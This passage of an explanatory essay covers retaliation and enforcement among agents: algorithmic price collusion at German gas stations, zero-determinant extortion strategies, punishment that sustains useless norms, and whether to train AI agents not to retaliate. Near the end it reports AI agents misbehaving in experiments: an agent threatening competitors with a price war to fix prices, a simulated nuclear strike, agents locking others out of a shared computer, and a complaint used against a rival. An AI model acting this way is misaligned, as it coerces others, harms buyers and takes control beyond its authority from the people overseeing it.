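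The best-known field evidence comes from gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, list the four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20 percent of stations met that test.

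Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. So the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Only stations with local competitors benefited. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did. If the software only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the results are good evidence that adoption weakened competition.

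The evidence of punishment is much weaker. Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately by cutting its own price, while its response to price increases did not change. Clark and Ershov compare this to trigger strategies and price matching, but a station would also answer a price cut if it only wanted to keep its customers. The price cuts were not imposed experimentally, so the data don't show what rivals would have charged without them, or whether a station lost more from its cut than it gained.

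The researchers also couldn't inspect the algorithms or tell whether competing stations used the same one. A shared supplier might coordinate prices directly, without any threat between stations. Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in pricing algorithms* that high prices can arise without traditional collusive strategies if sellers use algorithms that update prices very frequently. In their model, all sellers can charge more even if only one has the better technology. The German results don't fit that part of the model, because margins in small markets rose only when every station adopted algorithmic pricing. They are compatible with the case where all sellers have fast algorithms.

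Drivers pay more whichever mechanism is at work. The mechanism matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because a ban on punishment would do little if nobody was punishing, but it also matters for the law. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that American regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions by adopting pricing software on its own. Sellers may therefore use legal means to protect a pricing pattern that harms their customers.

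### Extortion

Enforcement can also harm the partner whose cooperation it maintains. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies that let one player fix a relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because the player chooses its probabilities of cooperating so that a determinant in the formula for long-run payoffs is always zero.

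With an extortion factor of 3, player A guarantees that

A's average − 1 = 3 × (B's average − 1)

A's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is thus three times B's. One strategy that achieves this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only B defected, 7/26 after only A defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

Suppose B always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which A cooperates. In the long run,

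c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11

A then averages 7/11 × 3 + 4/11 × 5 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and B averages 7/11 × 3 = 21/11, or about 1.91. A's surplus of 2.73 is three times B's 0.91. The ratio stays the same if B cooperates less.

| B's behavior | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

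B does best by always cooperating, and A cooperates less often after B defects. An experimenter who checked only whether A responds to defection and makes it unprofitable would correctly conclude that A enforces cooperation, but would miss the extortion. A defects in 4 rounds out of 11 even when B always cooperates, which shows that A is extorting B. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies but has a factor of 1, so both players get the same average payoff.

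Learning agents are easy to extort. Press and Dyson simulated a player with an extortion factor of 5 against a partner that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its own payoff. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner ended up with its highest possible payoff, about 3.94, while the partner earned 1.59.

A partner that understands the situation can refuse to submit. If B plays tit-for-tat against the factor-3 extortioner, the two end up defecting forever and get 1 each. B then gets 0.91 less per round than it would by submitting, and A gets 2.73 less. If A responds by switching to fair cooperation, B gets 3 per round, 1.09 more than by submitting. But if A follows a fixed program, B's resistance is futile, as Press and Dyson point out. This is another case of retaliation that deters nothing, even though B's complaint is justified.

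Extortion works on people in some conditions. In laboratory games described in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer partners. When the games were long and the participants knew their partner was a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners also withstand attempts to discipline them when they earn a bonus for being more competitive.

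Extortion works less well when it is common. If two players each try to claim three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so both get 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that extortionate strategies don't last in an evolving population, because opponents evolve to counteract them.

Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, extend the theory to games with discounting and more than two actions. "Enforcing" here means guaranteeing a relationship between expected payoffs against every possible opponent, which is stricter than deterring a partner that cares about its own payoff. They prove that if any strategy can guarantee a relationship, so can one that uses only the partner's last action and the player's own action probabilities from the previous round,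 so a longer memory gives a player no extra control. A computer can find such a strategy in polynomial time.

They derive the lowest discount factor at which a player can guarantee each relationship. For extortion with a factor of χ and the payoffs used here, their formula becomes

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1)

A factor of 3 requires a δ of about 0.69, and a factor of 10 only about 0.56, so the extortioner needs less patience when the split is more unequal. A player can guarantee exactly equal payoffs only as δ approaches 1, because with any discounting, tit-for-tat never fully makes up for a partner's first defection. Two grim trigger players can still sustain fair cooperation from δ = 1/2, because each has to deter only a partner that wants to earn more.

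### Punishment can stabilize almost any behavior

Punishment can also maintain customs that benefit nobody, unlike collusion and extortion, which benefit someone. Anthropologists trace this result to *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992).

Suppose ten agents follow a custom that costs each of them 2 points per round and has no benefit. If the other nine each take 1 point from anyone who breaks it, a deviator saves 2 points and loses 9. In general, complying is worthwhile if

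cost of complying < expected loss from punishment

This condition doesn't depend on the custom's value to the group. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment can stabilize.

Punishers also need a reason to punish. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that those who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors provide a public good, so cooperators who leave the punishing to others can exploit them. One possible solution is to threaten to punish agents that refuse to punish, as in the attack game described earlier, but this enforces a useless custom just as well as a useful one.

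Other forces must therefore explain why many norms are beneficial. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* attributes this to competition between groups, which spreads beneficial norms through conquest, imitation or migration. In the model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, however, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the individual, not on what it does for the group.

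*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* notes, however, that people in economic games mainly punish defectors and direct only a small share of punishment at cooperators. The theory shows that punishment can protect almost any norm, not that it usually protects bad ones. Still, an evaluator who finds that a group of agents reliably punishes deviations from a norm has learned very little about whether the norm is worth keeping.

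### Bystanders, excess and self-appointed enforcers

Enforcing even a good agreement can do unjustified harm, for example when punishment hurts bystanders. In Teo's shared-pot game, each of four agents has 20 tokens, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each agent. If A stops contributing and B retaliates by withholding its own tokens, the other two agents also lose the returns from B's tokens.

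| Contributions | A gets | B gets | C and D get |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 each |
| A withholds | 44 | 24 | 24 each |
| A and B withhold | 36 | 36 | 16 each |

B's retaliation costs A 8 tokens, but it also costs C and D 8 each, and B gains 12. If B can instead pay 1 token for every 3 it takes from a chosen agent, it can cancel A's gain of 12 by paying 4, without harming C or D. B's choice of method is also evidence about its motives, since the indiscriminate punishment earns it tokens immediately and the targeted one does not.

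A punishment can also be much harsher than deterrence requires. At δ = 0.9, a player who gains 2 points by defecting loses 18 points in later rounds under grim trigger and 2.7 under the repaired version of tit-for-tat, so either threat deters defection. The victim also loses 18 points under grim trigger, but gains 1.8 under repaired tit-for-tat. Abreu's result implies that harshness may be weak evidence of hostility, but this doesn't justify a harsh threat if a milder one would work and mistakes will sometimes trigger the punishment.

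Finally, an agent may enforce a rule that nobody authorized it to enforce. Claude Opus 5 threatened its vending-machine competitors with a price war unless they charged the retail prices it wanted, so it was trying to enforce terms it had set itself. A GPT-3.5 agent launched a nuclear attack on a nation that had recently acquired nuclear weapons. The exchange that Rivera and colleagues quote contains no ban on such weapons, and the agent's stated aims included dominance, but it could still have described the attack as enforcing a ban.

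An agent that stops cooperating withdraws something it was free to give. Authorization matters more when an agent takes control of something that is not its own, as some did in Anthropic's programming experiment by locking others out of a shared computer. Even if another agent has broken a rule, the people responsible for the system may not want one of the parties to decide the penalty.

### The case for and against training retaliation away

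These failures might suggest that developers should train agents never to retaliate. The best evidence for this comes from Sivachandran and Paleja, whose combined treatment nearly eliminated collusion between pricing algorithms. Such training requires no judgment about intentions and could also prevent feuds and excessive punishment.

But their penalty for retaliating depends only on how agents respond to one another, not on who benefits from their cooperation. In Werner's market, removing the threats that hold the price at 4 could save buyers up to 180 per round. In a prisoner's dilemma with no outsiders, removing the threats leads self-interested agents to defect, so each gets 1 instead of 3 and nobody gains.

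An agent that never retaliates is also easy to exploit, especially if other developers train their agents differently. Against a partner that always defects, an unconditional cooperator gets nothing, while a tit-for-tat player with δ = 0.9 gets a total of 9. Lerer and Peysakhovich found in Coins that learners that meet an unconditional cooperator learn to exploit it, so the damage goes beyond one game.

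*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* notes that the option to punish raises cooperation in experiments with public goods games, where people decide how much to contribute to a group. The losses from punishment sometimes exceed the gains, but a net benefit is more likely when people interact for longer and coordinate their punishment. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, use punishment to explain how people cooperate in groups too large for earlier evolutionary models to account for.

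There is therefore a strong case against removing retaliation everywhere, but it is weaker where agents can protect themselves in other ways or where their cooperation mainly harms others.

### Alternatives to removing all punishment

Limited retaliation is the easiest alternative for two agents. Generous tit-for-tat and the repaired version both deter patient partners from defecting and recover from mistakes with little loss. They avoid excessive punishment, but they can protect a cartel as well as a fair agreement. A mild punishment may even make a cartel more durable, because an accidental price cut no longer ends it.

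Leaving a partner avoids direct harm and denies a defector or extortioner further gains. It works only if the agent can find someone better and if defectors can't move on to new victims, as some agents trained by Russell and colleagues learned to do. Buyers may not have this option if every local seller belongs to the cartel.

An agent can also ask a third party to settle a dispute. This is the best option when the agents disagree about what the rule was or who may enforce it, and many of the agents in Anthropic's programming experiment eventually asked for a human decision. The threat of this deters agents only if the third party can find out what happened and act soon enough. Agents can also use complaints to attack rivals, as when GPT-5.6 Sol reported Opus for matching Sol's own price cut.

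The most promising approach to collusion is to remove punishment only where the agents' cooperation harms outsiders. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy to keep prices high. Developers could apply the training penalty in those markets and leave retaliation intact in other settings, such as a team of agents that share work.

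Price cuts that punish a rival are hard to tell from ordinary competition, and a rule against every matching price cut could keep prices higher than they would be without it. Regulators would also need to know whom the cooperation harms, which they cannot learn from the algorithms' payoffs alone.
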